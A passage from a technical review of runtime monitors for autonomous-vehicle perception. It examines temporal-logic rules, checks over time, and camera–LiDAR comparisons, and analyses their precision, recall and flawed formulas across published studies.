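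### A formula that does not match its description

The second PerceMon rule has a different problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it in words as requiring that each object's box overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. In the notation used above, their formula is

∀a: previous(∃b: (b = a ⇒ overlap(a, b) ≥ 0.3))

where overlap(a, b) is the share of a's box that b's box covers. The preprint and the version that Springer published have the same formula, so it is not an error that crept in between the two.

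In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose that car 7 jumps from the left of the image to the right between two frames, and that the earlier frame also contains a parked van numbered 8. The formula is true as long as some object b in the earlier frame makes the bracket true. The van does this whatever the boxes look like, because 8 is not equal to 7 and the implication is therefore true, so the rule holds and the jump causes no alarm.

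The printed rule cannot fail when the earlier frame has two or more objects, because at least one always has a different number. The CARLA runs averaged 2, 5 and 10 objects, so in the busier runs the rule could hardly ever have raised an alarm. It can fail only if the earlier frame has a single object and that object jumps, or if the earlier frame has no objects, since then no b exists. A pedestrian who appears on an empty road would therefore break the rule for smooth trajectories even when moving smoothly.

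The formula has two obvious repairs. If "and" replaces the implication, every object must have an overlapping box in the earlier frame, so each new arrival sets off an alarm. If "for all" replaces "there exists", only jumps set off alarms. The description in words fits either version. Formal notation has an advantage here because the author must choose one, though that choice can still be wrong.

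Hekmatnejad and colleagues make similar slips. Their overlap rule correctly uses "for all", but their general template for following one object over time again puts an implication under "there exists". Another formula is meant to require that some car reach a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds. Because the formula uses a single name for the car, their definitions fix the confidence at its value in the starting frame, so the printed version requires a confidence above 0.9 in that frame.

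PerceMon's code may well contain a correct version of its rule, but the experiment can't confirm this, because a rule that can almost never fail takes about as long to evaluate as one that works. Injecting a single jump while a second object was in view would have exposed the difference. People who write such rules by hand, including the inventors of the logics, evidently make mistakes in them. In crowded scenes this mistake keeps the monitor from raising alarms, so a test that counted only false alarms would give the faulty rule a good score.

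### Rules as requirements

The studies of these logics treat a rule chiefly as a requirement, so measuring recall and precision was probably not their aim. If a carmaker specifies that an object's class must not change after the first second, output in which it changes after that fails the specification, and no one needs labels to establish the failure. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a detector should find every object within LiDAR range or every object above a certain size in pixels. They argue that until someone decides, any behaviour is acceptable and there is nothing to test. Fainekos and colleagues add that carmakers and their suppliers have no formal way to exchange such requirements.

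Engineers can also use rules to search unlabelled recordings for suspicious passages, which they can then inspect or rebuild in a simulator. This is useful because labels are expensive and, as the audits of Lyft Level 5 showed, contain errors. Many rules rest on physical facts that hold without labels. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, one of the researchers, calls them "sanity conditions" in an account by USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he works. For example, a car visible in one frame should be near the same place in the next.

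This is a good reason to use rules in development, but it does not apply to a monitor that raises alarms on the road, because the vehicle has to act on an alarm, and acting helps only if something is actually wrong. Also, not all the published requirements are facts about the physical world. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules requires that a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8 not overlap any other detected box during the next second. Two people walking side by side would break it. Another requires that the boxes of cars never grow, which is true only in traffic where no car gets closer. In the six KITTI frames, one car's box grows by about 1.5% between two frames, which is enough to violate the rule.

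A satisfied rule can be just as uninformative. The pedestrian rule holds on the six frames only because no pedestrian there exceeds a confidence of 0.8, so the rule never applies. Another rule, meant to test the tracker, requires an object that leaves on the right to reappear, if at all, on the right. It holds on these frames because the tracker mixed up the identity numbers. A pedestrian near the right edge has the number 3 in frame 2 and 5 in frame 3, and is gone in frame 4. The rule only checks objects that keep the same number for at least two frames before disappearing, so the tracking error keeps it from checking this pedestrian.

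Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their rules assume that the detector always detects objects and that each tracked object has a unique identity. These are two of the things a perception monitor most needs to check. As a substitute for identity numbers, they propose matching boxes that overlap and have the same class. This would make a rule less dependent on the tracker, but the rule could not catch a class flip, since the boxes before and after the flip would no longer match.

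### Comparing detectors without labels

Rules may be better suited to comparing two detectors on the same video, where a flaw in the rule affects both. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to compare YOLO and SqueezeDet in this way. USC Viterbi's account of the study describes missed and misclassified objects as the most common failures and ghost objects as also common, but gives no figures. In one example, the detector mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian; seen from behind, the bicycle's tyre looks like a thin vertical line. Without labels, a broken rule cannot by itself show which of these errors occurred, so presumably someone identified them by looking at the images.

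In *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023) ran two detectors on ten short clips from YouTube dashcam videos, four in fog and six at night, each with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The first detector was YOLOv3, and the second was IA-YOLO, which adjusts properties such as contrast and haze in the image before passing it to the same kind of detector. They used PerceMon to check whether, after a pedestrian was detected with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence stayed above 0.25 for the next four frames.

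YOLO breaks the rule in six of the ten clips, including all four in fog. IA-YOLO satisfies it in all ten and has the higher quality value in each. All six violations have a value of −0.25, the lowest that a drop in confidence can produce under this rule. That value corresponds to a confidence of zero, so YOLO apparently lost the pedestrian completely for at least one frame. The pedestrian is unlikely to have left the picture, because IA-YOLO satisfied the rule on the same clips.

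This is reasonable evidence that IA-YOLO more reliably keeps detecting pedestrians it has already found in such conditions, but weaker evidence that it finds more of them. The rule applies only after a detector has reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3, so a detector that never reported one at that confidence would satisfy it in every clip. A false detection with steady confidence would also satisfy it. Mallick and colleagues have no labels with which to check for missed or false detections. All ten clips contain a crossing pedestrian, so the study also cannot show how often a detector would break the rule on an ordinary drive.

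The later *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* comes closer to reporting recall. Its monitor uses logical abstractions of the training labels and of successive frames. According to the summary of its results, the monitor identified "most" of the abnormalities on public datasets, but the summary gives neither a percentage nor a false-alarm rate.

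The logics do not prevent measuring either. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that an STPL formula can use both the detector's output and the correct labels, and set limits on how far and how often the two may differ. But their own examples always use only one of the two, and the experiments they list among their contributions measure computation time.

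## How often are alarms from checks over time correct?

Researchers who built consistency checks over time counted how many of their alarms were correct, which the temporal-logic studies did not do. In the two studies that inspected alarms by hand, at least 84% of the alarms of each kind pointed to a real error. Neither study counted the errors that raised no alarm, but two other tests suggest that there were many.

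### A dictionary of normal boxes

Chen and colleagues' KITTI monitor has two parts, one of which is a dictionary of where, and at what size, each class appears in human labels. They built it from the labels of eleven KITTI recordings, dividing the image (1,242 by 375 pixels) into 54 rectangles, nine across and six down. For each class, the dictionary lists every rectangle that contained the centre of a labelled box, with the smallest and largest box sizes recorded there.

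When the detector reports an object, the monitor looks up the object's class and rectangle in the dictionary. If there is no entry, it raises a location alarm. If there is an entry but the box is smaller or larger than any labelled one, it raises a size alarm. In one frame, the camera detector Faster R-CNN classified a traffic light as a van. Every labelled van in that part of the image was larger, so the monitor raised a size alarm.

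Chen and colleagues expect the dictionary to improve with more recordings, which should reduce false alarms. They don't mention that the monitor also becomes more permissive with every recording, because a new label can only add a rectangle or widen a range. A single wrong label can also make the monitor miss errors permanently. For example, if an annotator once labelled a traffic light as a van, the monitor would accept the same mistake from the detector.

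These two checks use one frame at a time. To find lost objects, the monitor compares successive frames and treats a disappearance as normal only at the left and right edges of the image, where objects leave the view. If a car vanishes from the middle of the image, the monitor raises an alarm in the first frame without it, whereas PerceMon's rule for consistent detections raises one only when the car returns. The disadvantage is that the monitor can also raise an alarm when a car has just driven behind a lorry.

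### A tracker that ignores class

The other part of the monitor checks for class flips. A tracker predicts where each object from the previous frame should be now, without using the boxes' classes. The monitor then checks the classes of all boxes whose centres lie within a circle around that position. If none matches the object's old class, it reports a class flip. In one KITTI recording, it reported a flip when Faster R-CNN classified a bus as a truck, which is correct in KITTI, and then as a tram one frame later.

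The circle is meant to prevent false alarms when the tracker makes a mistake. Suppose a car and a truck drive side by side and the tracker matches the truck to the car's new box. Without the circle, the monitor would report that the truck had become a car. The circle lets the monitor also find the truck's own box nearby, so it raises no alarm.

Chen and colleagues write that the monitor is certain to detect class flips as long as the tracker's position error never exceeds the circle's radius. Their definitions instead support the guarantee that an object with an unchanged class never causes a false alarm. The monitor can still miss a flip if, for example, the detector relabels a car as a van while a second car is inside the circle, because the monitor then finds the class "car" there and raises no alarm. A larger circle therefore reduces false alarms but misses more flips. They set the radius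 to zero in their experiments.

### Injected errors and real detections

In their first test, Chen and colleagues inserted 376 random errors into KITTI labels. In the second, they ran the monitor on the output of a fine-tuned Faster R-CNN in five recordings and checked every alarm by hand. The totals below for real detections cover all five recordings.

| Alarm | Injected errors caught | False alarms, injected test | Correct alarms, real detections | False alarms, real detections | Monitor precision, real detections |
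|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 27 of 34 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong size | 47 of 50 | 6 | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Lost object | 109 of 112 | 10 | 486 | 79 | 86% |
| Class flip | 180 of 180 | 2 | 153 | 14 | 92% |
| All | 363 of 376 | 23 | 685 | 101 | 87% |

The monitor caught 97% of the injected errors, including every class flip, but that rate depends on the mix of errors the experimenters chose. Class flips made up nearly half of the injected errors but only about a fifth of the alarms on real detections. The injected flips were also easy to find because the surrounding boxes were human labels, so the tracker was unlikely to make mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for locations to the small variety of scenes in the eleven recordings, and the two false flip alarms to the zero radius.

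On real detections, 685 of 786 alarms were correct. Precision ranged from 85% to 94% across the five recordings, so the result does not depend on any single recording. Nearly three quarters of the alarms concerned lost objects, and cars that drove behind something probably caused many of the 79 false alarms of this type.

The 786 alarms are not independent. One recording supplied 78 of the 153 correct flip alarms. Each change of class sets off a new alarm, so one vehicle that the detector kept relabeling as car or van could account for dozens. Chen and colleagues don't report how many different objects set off the alarms.

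The paper's introduction gives a "success rate of 84%" for both parts of the monitor on KITTI. The paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated, and it isn't in either results table. The size alarms on real detections also have a precision of exactly 84% (42 of 50), but the introduction's figure covers all the alarms. The 87% in the table above is easier to defend because it can be recalculated from the published counts.

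The share of alarms that were correct doesn't show recall, the share of errors that the monitor caught. The monitor would have caught 69% of Faster R-CNN's errors if there were 1,000 in the five recordings, but only 14% if there were 5,000, and the published counts are compatible with both. Chen and colleagues could probably have measured recall with KITTI's labels, which they had already used for the injected errors.

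The 2026 journal successor, *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, is by Rongjie Yan, Chih-Hong Cheng and two new co-authors. It keeps the dictionary and the tracker that ignores class, but calls them "spatial abstraction" and "temporal abstraction". It used open-source detectors, and a companion dataset is public. The abstract gives no rates, so its results can't be compared with those from 2021.

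### Flicker, brief appearances and triple boxes

In 2020, Kang and colleagues tested simpler checks on SSD, a detector trained on still photographs, using night video from a fixed street camera. Two of the checks apply the rule that an object may change between present and absent at most once within a set time. A car that drives into view changes once, so it passes. Two changes break the rule, setting off the "flicker" check if an object vanishes and returns, or the "appear" check if it appears and promptly vanishes. A third check, "multibox", flags three overlapping boxes on a single vehicle.

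In random samples of 50 alarms per check, SSD's output was wrong for 48 of the flicker alarms (96%), 44 of the appear alarms (88%) and all 50 of the multibox alarms (100%). Kang and colleagues also ran multibox on nuScenes but give only one figure for it, so the 100% may not come from the street video alone.

The other two flicker alarms and six appear alarms came from mistakes in the short piece of code that the checks use to link boxes belonging to the same object. Kang and colleagues also give a precision of 100% for both checks, which counts alarms caused by linking mistakes as correct. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a perception monitor, because an alarm caused by a mistake in the monitor's own linking code is a false alarm.

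Some of the errors would have escaped a simple check on the detector's confidence. Kang and colleagues looked at the ten most confident errors that each check had found on the street video, and some had a higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. (A flickering car has no box in the missing frame, so they used the average confidence of the boxes around it.)

Kang and colleagues also used the alarms for training. Their software automatically added or corrected boxes, and they retrained the SSD detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check. Its mean average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall over classes, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on the street video. Corrections based mostly on false alarms would be unlikely to produce this gain, although some of it may come from training on frames from the same street.

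The problem that SSD (2016) illustrates is still current. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a video detection system for small devices, describes detectors that lose a visible object for a frame because of partial occlusion, a lighting change or motion blur. The system keeps an established object in its output for up to two consecutive missed detections if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. A flicker check that runs after such a step cannot detect the gaps that the step has filled, so it has to use the detector's raw output.

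### What fifty alarms can show

A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty. For a share p observed in a random sample of n, a common 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For the appear check, p is 0.88 and n is 50, which gives a range from 76% to 94%. The flicker check's 96% gives 87% to 99%, so the sample does not establish that flicker alarms are more reliable than appear alarms. Even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true precision of 93%.

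These intervals account only for random sampling of alarms from the same footage, so they don't cover a change of camera, city or detector. A camera on a moving car is harder to handle than one on a pole because the whole image shifts between frames, which gives the linking code more chances to make mistakes.

A larger sample of alarms would narrow the intervals but could not be used to estimate recall, since it would contain none of the errors that raised no alarm. Estimating recall requires inspecting frames that the monitor did not flag, though a modest number would be enough. As an invented example, suppose that a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 frames and that 264 of these alarms are correct, a precision of 88%. An inspector then examines 50 of the 9,700 unflagged frames, chosen at random, and finds an error in five. That suggests about 970 missed faulty frames and a recall of 21%. The interval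 is wide, from about 11% to 38%, but it would rule out the monitor catching most errors. Kang and colleagues could have reported a similar estimate by inspecting one more sample of the size they had already inspected for each check.

Checks over time are likely to have low recall, because a detector that keeps missing the same object doesn't trigger them. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a detector that finds nothing in either of two similar images is 0% accurate and 100% consistent.

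### Gaps scored against KITTI's labels

An earlier study, *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), did compare such alarms with labels. It looked for missed cars with a tracker that predicts where each known car should be in the next frame. If no detection overlaps the predicted box by at least half, the system flags a gap, which may be a missed car or a mistake by the tracker. A classifier then separates the two, using features such as the predicted box's position, size and overlap with other boxes.

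Three detectors, all trained only on images from a video game, were tested on KITTI and on game footage. If every gap counts as an alarm, the score is the share of gaps where the detector had missed a car. With the classifier, the score is average precision, which summarises precision over all possible alarm thresholds.

| Detector | KITTI, every gap flagged | KITTI, with classifier | Game, every gap flagged | Game, with classifier |
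|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Without the classifier, 71% of Faster R-CNN's gaps on KITTI were real misses, compared with the 86% that Chen and colleagues found by hand for lost objects. The studies used different trackers and trained the detector on different data, so the figures can't be compared closely. But the lower figure suggests that the method doesn't always keep false alarms to about one in seven.

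Alarms were more often correct with better detectors, and RRC was the best of the three detectors. Better detectors leave fewer errors to catch, which alone would lower the share of correct alarms, so false alarms evidently became rarer too. One likely reason is that a weak detector produces more ghost objects that come and go, which the tracker follows, reporting a gap when they vanish.

The scores measure only how well the system sorts the gaps it has found. The system misses objects that the detector never reports, and it also misses the start of many tracks. If the detector first reports a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway, those ten frames don't count as a gap, because the tracker had nothing to follow yet.

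Their study does allow a rough estimate of how much a check over time misses. They built a second check that compares the left and right images of a stereo camera, and measured how often the two checks agreed. On KITTI with RRC, the stereo check reported 1,509 missed cars, and the check over time reported 493 (33%) of them. On the game footage, it reported 2,637 of 8,572 (31%).

The check over time has a recall of about a third if we treat the stereo check's reports as a fair sample of all missed cars, which they aren't quite. Some of the stereo reports are false, and on the game footage two reports had to overlap by 70% to count as the same error, so the true agreement may be higher. But neither count includes cars that the detector missed in both images and in every frame, which pushes the real recall down. I would not rely on the exact figure, but it is hard to reconcile with a check that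 catches most missed objects.

Yatbaz and colleagues did measure recall on natural errors, using their activation-based monitor on nuScenes. At the threshold where it catches half of the frames with a missed object, it also flags 23.9% of the clean frames. On the test set, that makes about 459 correct alarms and 1,219 false ones, a precision of 27%. This isn't directly comparable with the 87% for the check for gaps and flips, because the nuScenes monitor is tested on every missed object in the stretch of road ahead, including those that never had a box. The check for gaps and flips raises alarms only where the detector's outputs contradict each other, and the errors it misses don't lower its precision.

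### Errors that leave no gap

In the study that introduced Fixy, Kang and colleagues ran the three street-video checks (flicker, appear and multibox) on a LiDAR detector's output in five Lyft scenes, removed every error these found, and then used Fixy to search for errors the checks had missed.

For this search they turned Fixy's scoring around, so that implausible tracks rank first. They replaced each probability score p with 1 − p before averaging the logarithms. The truck from the earlier example, with scores of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, then gets

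(ln 0.63 + ln 0.61 + ln 0.79) / 3 = −0.40

A track with erratic box sizes and speeds might have scores of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 (invented values), which give −0.03. The erratic track ranks higher, so an inspector sees it first.

Of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling, which picks detections whose confidence is close to the threshold. If every scene supplied ten candidates, Fixy found 41 errors in 50 candidates and uncertainty sampling found 21. Some of the errors Fixy found had confidence as high as 95%, too far from the threshold for uncertainty sampling to pick them.

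The older checks had missed these errors because many of the tracks had no missing frames, and so no flicker, and lasted more than two frames, so the appear check accepted them. In one example, the detector reports a truck whose boxes overlap from frame to frame, as a real truck's would, but change in an implausible way. A rule that only checks whether a box is present cannot detect this, but Fixy can because it also scores volumes and speeds.

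The result shows that flicker, appear and multibox together missed at least about 40 errors in five scenes. There may be more further down Fixy's list. Kang and colleagues don't report how many errors the three checks caught in those scenes, so recall is unknown here too.

Fixy's 82% is also not comparable with the 88% to 100% for the older checks. The older checks' figures come from random samples of all their alarms, whereas Fixy's comes from the candidates it ranked as most suspicious, and precision would presumably be lower among lower-ranked candidates. Fixy was built to search recordings in batches. A version that raises alarms on the road would need a cut-off score, and nobody has measured Fixy's precision with one.

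### Tracking errors

Most of these studies treat tracking errors only as a source of false alarms. When a tracker confuses a car with a truck, the monitor of Chen and colleagues may report a class flip even though the detector classified both correctly. The eight false flicker and appear alarms on the street video also came from wrong links by the tracker. But a planner relies on tracks, and a lost tracking history contributed to the crash in Tempe, so it matters whether a monitor can detect tracking errors themselves.

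No test on KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo Open appears to score the detection of identity switches separately. *The Detection and Rectification for Identity-Switch Based on the Unfalsified Control* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, using the detector YOLOX on MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos. Its method assumes that a person's appearance stays roughly the same. For each track, it stores a numerical description of the person every five frames and measures how far the current description differs from the earlier ones. The difference changes only briefly if someone walks behind a lamp post, but it persists and its variance rises if the track has jumped to another person. When the variance stays above a threshold for more than ten frames, the method declares an identity switch.

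The method detected 51.6% of 554 switches, or about 286. Huang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 5.3%, defined as the proportion of switches "incorrectly detected". If that means 5.3% of the 554, there were about 29 false alarms and the precision was about 91%. If it refers to tracks without a switch, the published numbers are not enough to calculate precision. In their example, a switch occurs at frame 40 and the method flags it at frame 53.

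After detecting an identity switch, the method restored the original identity in 23.1% of cases and gave the track a new number in the other 76.9%. A new number stops the software from confusing two people, but the software also loses the link between the person and their earlier movements.

*Split and Connect* (2021) trains a network to find the point where a track changes identity. It suggests that one reason these switches are hard to spot is that an object's appearance description usually changes gradually around them. This makes sense if most switches happen while two people overlap, since each box then contains part of both.

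*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) instead checks whether a tracker's assumptions still hold, such as how often the sensor detects the object and how many spurious measurements it produces. In simulation, the check reliably detected when the sensor became less accurate. Identity switches cannot occur with only one object, and the paper leaves the extension to several objects for future work.

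## How well do checks between sensors work?

Comparing camera and LiDAR detections can reveal a pedestrian whom the camera detector never reports, provided the LiDAR detector finds her. A check that only tracks the camera's detections over time cannot catch this error. In the one test on recorded driving that inspected the alarms raised by comparing sensors, nearly all were correct. But a comparison cannot reveal objects that both detectors miss, and on nuScenes these are about half of the objects missed by at least one detector.

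### A LiDAR box without a camera box

The basic check raises an alarm when a LiDAR box, projected into the camera image, overlaps no camera box. In the projection, a point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead of it lands at the horizontal pixel position

u = f · X/Z + c

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and c is the horizontal centre of the image. The vertical position follows in the same way.

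Kang and colleagues publish a short Python version of this check, which has two gaps. It ignores camera boxes that have no matching LiDAR box, so it raises no alarm when only the camera detector finds a pedestrian. The projection also discards distance, since doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged. Suppose one car is 20 metres ahead and another is 40 metres ahead, partly behind the first. If the LiDAR detector finds both cars and the camera detector finds only the nearer one, both projected boxes overlap the single camera box and the check passes. Allowing each camera box to match only one LiDAR box would close the second gap.

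A 2020 test on nuScenes compared vehicle boxes from the LiDAR detector PointPillars with boxes from the camera detector SSD. Of 50 alarms drawn at random, 49 (98%) pointed to a real error, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to above 99%. The test did not measure recall.

The definition of a correct alarm almost guarantees high precision. When a LiDAR box has no matching camera detection, usually either the camera detector missed a real object or the LiDAR detector reported one that isn't there, and both count as errors. A false alarm requires something unusual, such as a projection error or a car that the LiDAR can see over an obstacle but the camera cannot. A correct alarm can still be unimportant, because a miss by the camera detector doesn't affect the planner if the car's software already relies on the LiDAR box.

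The camera detector, SSD, was also very weak, with a mean average precision of 10.6 out of 100 on this data. It presumably missed most vehicles, so almost any correct LiDAR box would
 trigger a correct alarm. When Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on boxes projected from the LiDAR detector, its score rose to 14.1, which suggests that the LiDAR detector was usually right. With a better camera detector, real disagreements would be rarer and projection errors would cause a larger share of the alarms, so the 98% figure may not hold for current detectors.

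### Which sensor is wrong

*VaLID* (2024) shows that on KITTI, a LiDAR detector produces ghost objects at every level of confidence, so its confidence doesn't show which sensor is wrong when the camera and the LiDAR disagree. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier frames and distrusting the sensor that differs more from the prediction, but only as an optional extension.

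Statistics can help identify a sensor with a lasting fault. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes a method tested on simulated roadside sensors with overlapping views. The method computes a miss ratio for each sensor, which is the share of objects the sensor missed out of those it should have seen according to the other sensors' reports. In a test at a CARLA intersection with two LiDARs, one LiDAR's view was partly blocked, as if by a splash of mud, and its rising miss ratio identified it as the faulty sensor.

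Miss ratios alone can point to the wrong sensor. On a simulated motorway, the experimenters made one radar's tracker too quick to accept new tracks, so it reported many ghost objects. The two neighbouring radars were healthy, but their miss ratios rose because they could not confirm the ghosts. The method also averages over five-second intervals and assumes that only one sensor is faulty, so it is better suited to finding a dirty lens than to catching one missed pedestrian.

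### Four outputs compared in Apollo

A third sensor makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement between two others. Antonante and colleagues tested this in the LGSVL simulator with Apollo 7, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their simulated car had a front camera, a front radar and a LiDAR, each with its own detector, and a fusion module that merged the three results. They ran 18 tests, comparing each of the six pairs of these four outputs by the number of obstacles, their positions (with a tolerance of 2.5 metres) and their classes.

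The researchers built ten scenarios to strain the software, and varied the time of day and the weather. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. In others, an overturned truck blocks the lane, a cyclist crosses in front of the car, or two turkeys walk into the road. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 samples, about eight minutes of driving. They used 1,320 samples for training and 165, or about 50 seconds of driving, for the final test. Training and test samples came from the same scenarios, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work in a new scenario.

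The best method for locating faults was a probabilistic model called a factor graph. It estimates from the training samples how common each fault is and how reliably each test responds to it, then finds the most probable combination of faults given the 18 test results. If the camera disagrees with the radar, the LiDAR and the fused output while those three agree, the camera is probably at fault. However, the fusion module may have copied another sensor's error, so the fused output is not independent evidence.

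The researchers compared the factor graph with two simple baselines. When a test fails, one baseline marks both outputs as faulty, and the other marks only the output that is lower in a fixed ranking (radar highest, then fusion, LiDAR and camera). The table gives accuracies for the 18 tests without comparisons over time. "Locating" means correctly identifying which of the four outputs, or which of the modules that produced them, are faulty. "Detecting" means deciding only whether any output is faulty.

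| Method | Locating, outputs | Locating, modules | Locating, all | Detecting, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| Neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the lower-ranked output | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both outputs | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 89.1% |

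The factor graph's accuracy over outputs and modules together is 93.30%, less than a percentage point above the fixed ranking's. Antonante and colleagues describe 96.72% as its overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the outputs.

Accuracy also overstates how well every method here works, because most possible faults are absent at any moment. Each of the 165 test samples has 12 possible output faults (four outputs, three kinds each), for a total of 1,980 verdicts. The factor graph's published precision of 85.22% and recall of 67.12% are consistent only with 146 real faults, 98 of them found, and 17 false alarms. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6% accurate on the outputs, which is higher than the baseline that blames both. The factor graph's 67% recall therefore describes its performance better than its 97% accuracy.

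The elaborate methods were no better than the baselines at simply raising an alarm. The "smallest set of faults" method and both baselines raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, and were right on 147 of the 165 samples. The factor graph was right on 146, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Most methods had a precision above 90% and a recall above 80% on this easier task. Adding comparisons between successive samples raised the best precision for locating output faults from around 90% to 97%.

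### When the counts agree

The test for missed and ghost objects compares only the number of obstacles in the region that both sensors cover. Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and a van is 40 metres ahead. The LiDAR detector finds both, but the camera detector finds the van, misses the car and reports a ghost 10 metres to one side of the car. Both detectors report two obstacles, so the test passes despite the camera detector's two errors.

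In this example, the position test detects the error. It pairs the obstacles so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, which matches the van with the van and the ghost with the car. The ghost and the car are 10 metres apart, well over the tolerance, so the monitor raises an alarm, but it reports a misplaced object instead of a missed one. This detection depends on pairing obstacles however far apart they are. Many matching programs don't pair distant objects, and with such a limit both tests would pass.

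The published scores could not show this weakness, because Antonante and colleagues used the same three tests to produce their labels. They compared the number, position and class of the obstacles in each output with the simulator's true list. In the example, the camera's output has two obstacles, which is the true number, so the label includes no missed object and no ghost. A monitor that reports only a position error is therefore scored as fully correct.

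Counting can also cause false alarms. The shared region ends 5 metres from the nearest lane. If the LiDAR detector places a parked car 4.9 metres from the lane and the camera detector places it at 5.1 metres, only one of them counts it, and the test fails even though both detectors found the car.

This weakness also undermines a mathematical guarantee. Antonante and colleagues show that their set of tests can correctly locate up to five simultaneous faults if each test fails whenever anything it compares is faulty. The number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, and to zero if a test may pass despite any fault. A test that compares object counts belongs in the last group, because a ghost object can restore the count.

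On nuScenes, the activation-based monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues flags 50.2% of clean frames at 80% recall. The Apollo monitors look far better, but their test used simulated data, familiar scenarios and labels made with the monitor's own rules.

Matching individual objects is stricter than counting them. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) requires every object near the autonomous car to have a counterpart from the other sensor with a similar class, distance, width and height. But objects in different directions can be at similar distances. In the example, the missed car is 20 metres away and the ghost, 10 metres to one side of it, is about 22 metres away. If the two had a similar class and size and the distance threshold allowed the difference, the monitor could still pair them and raise no alarm.

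The monitor was tested on a one-eighth-scale model car in three static scenes. It reported an inconsistency when only the LiDAR camera could see a wooden dummy inside the safety zone. It correctly raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both sensors saw a traffic light. These results show that the program works as intended, but three scenes are too few to estimate error rates. Both channels also used the same detector, YOLO Nano, and apparently took their distances from the same LiDAR camera, so their errors may well coincide.

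### Objects that both detectors miss

Aslam and colleagues treat two empty lists as consistent, as any comparison of outputs must unless it has other evidence. The monitor can therefore miss an error when both detectors miss the same object. This happened in an extra scenario of the Apollo experiment, in which a deer crossed the road. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera detector did not, so the monitor raised an alarm and correctly attributed the error to the camera. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR detector missed it too. For a few metres, the camera and LiDAR outputs matched because neither included the deer, and the alarm stopped. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

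If two detectors miss the same deer and are otherwise correct, their counts agree, so a test that compares the counts always passes. The simplest probabilistic model that Antonante and colleagues describe instead makes the test less likely to pass when both detectors are faulty than when only one is, because it treats each fault as a separate chance for the test to fail. For example, with invented values, if the test detects a fault in either detector 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the model gives it a 10% chance of passing when one detector is faulty and a 1% chance when both are.

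Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide data on how often this happens on real roads. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, they ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a LiDAR detector (TransFusion-L) separately on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which of the 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the objects missed by at least one detector could be revealed by a perfect comparison in both directions.

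| Distance from the car | Both find it | Only one finds it | Neither finds it | Misses that a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 28% |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 50% |

No check that only compares these two outputs can have a recall above 50% for missed objects on this data. The one-way check from 2020 would reach at most 36%, because it ignores the 8.6% of objects that only the camera detector finds. The share of objects that neither detector finds is above average for some classes, at 46.0% for bicycles and 37.1% for pedestrians.

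The 50% figure may overstate how much the comparison helps the planner. If the fusion module keeps every object that either detector reports, its output lacks only objects that both detectors missed, and comparing the detectors can't reveal those. The comparison's alarms about missed objects matter only where the fusion module would wrongly discard an object that one sensor had found.

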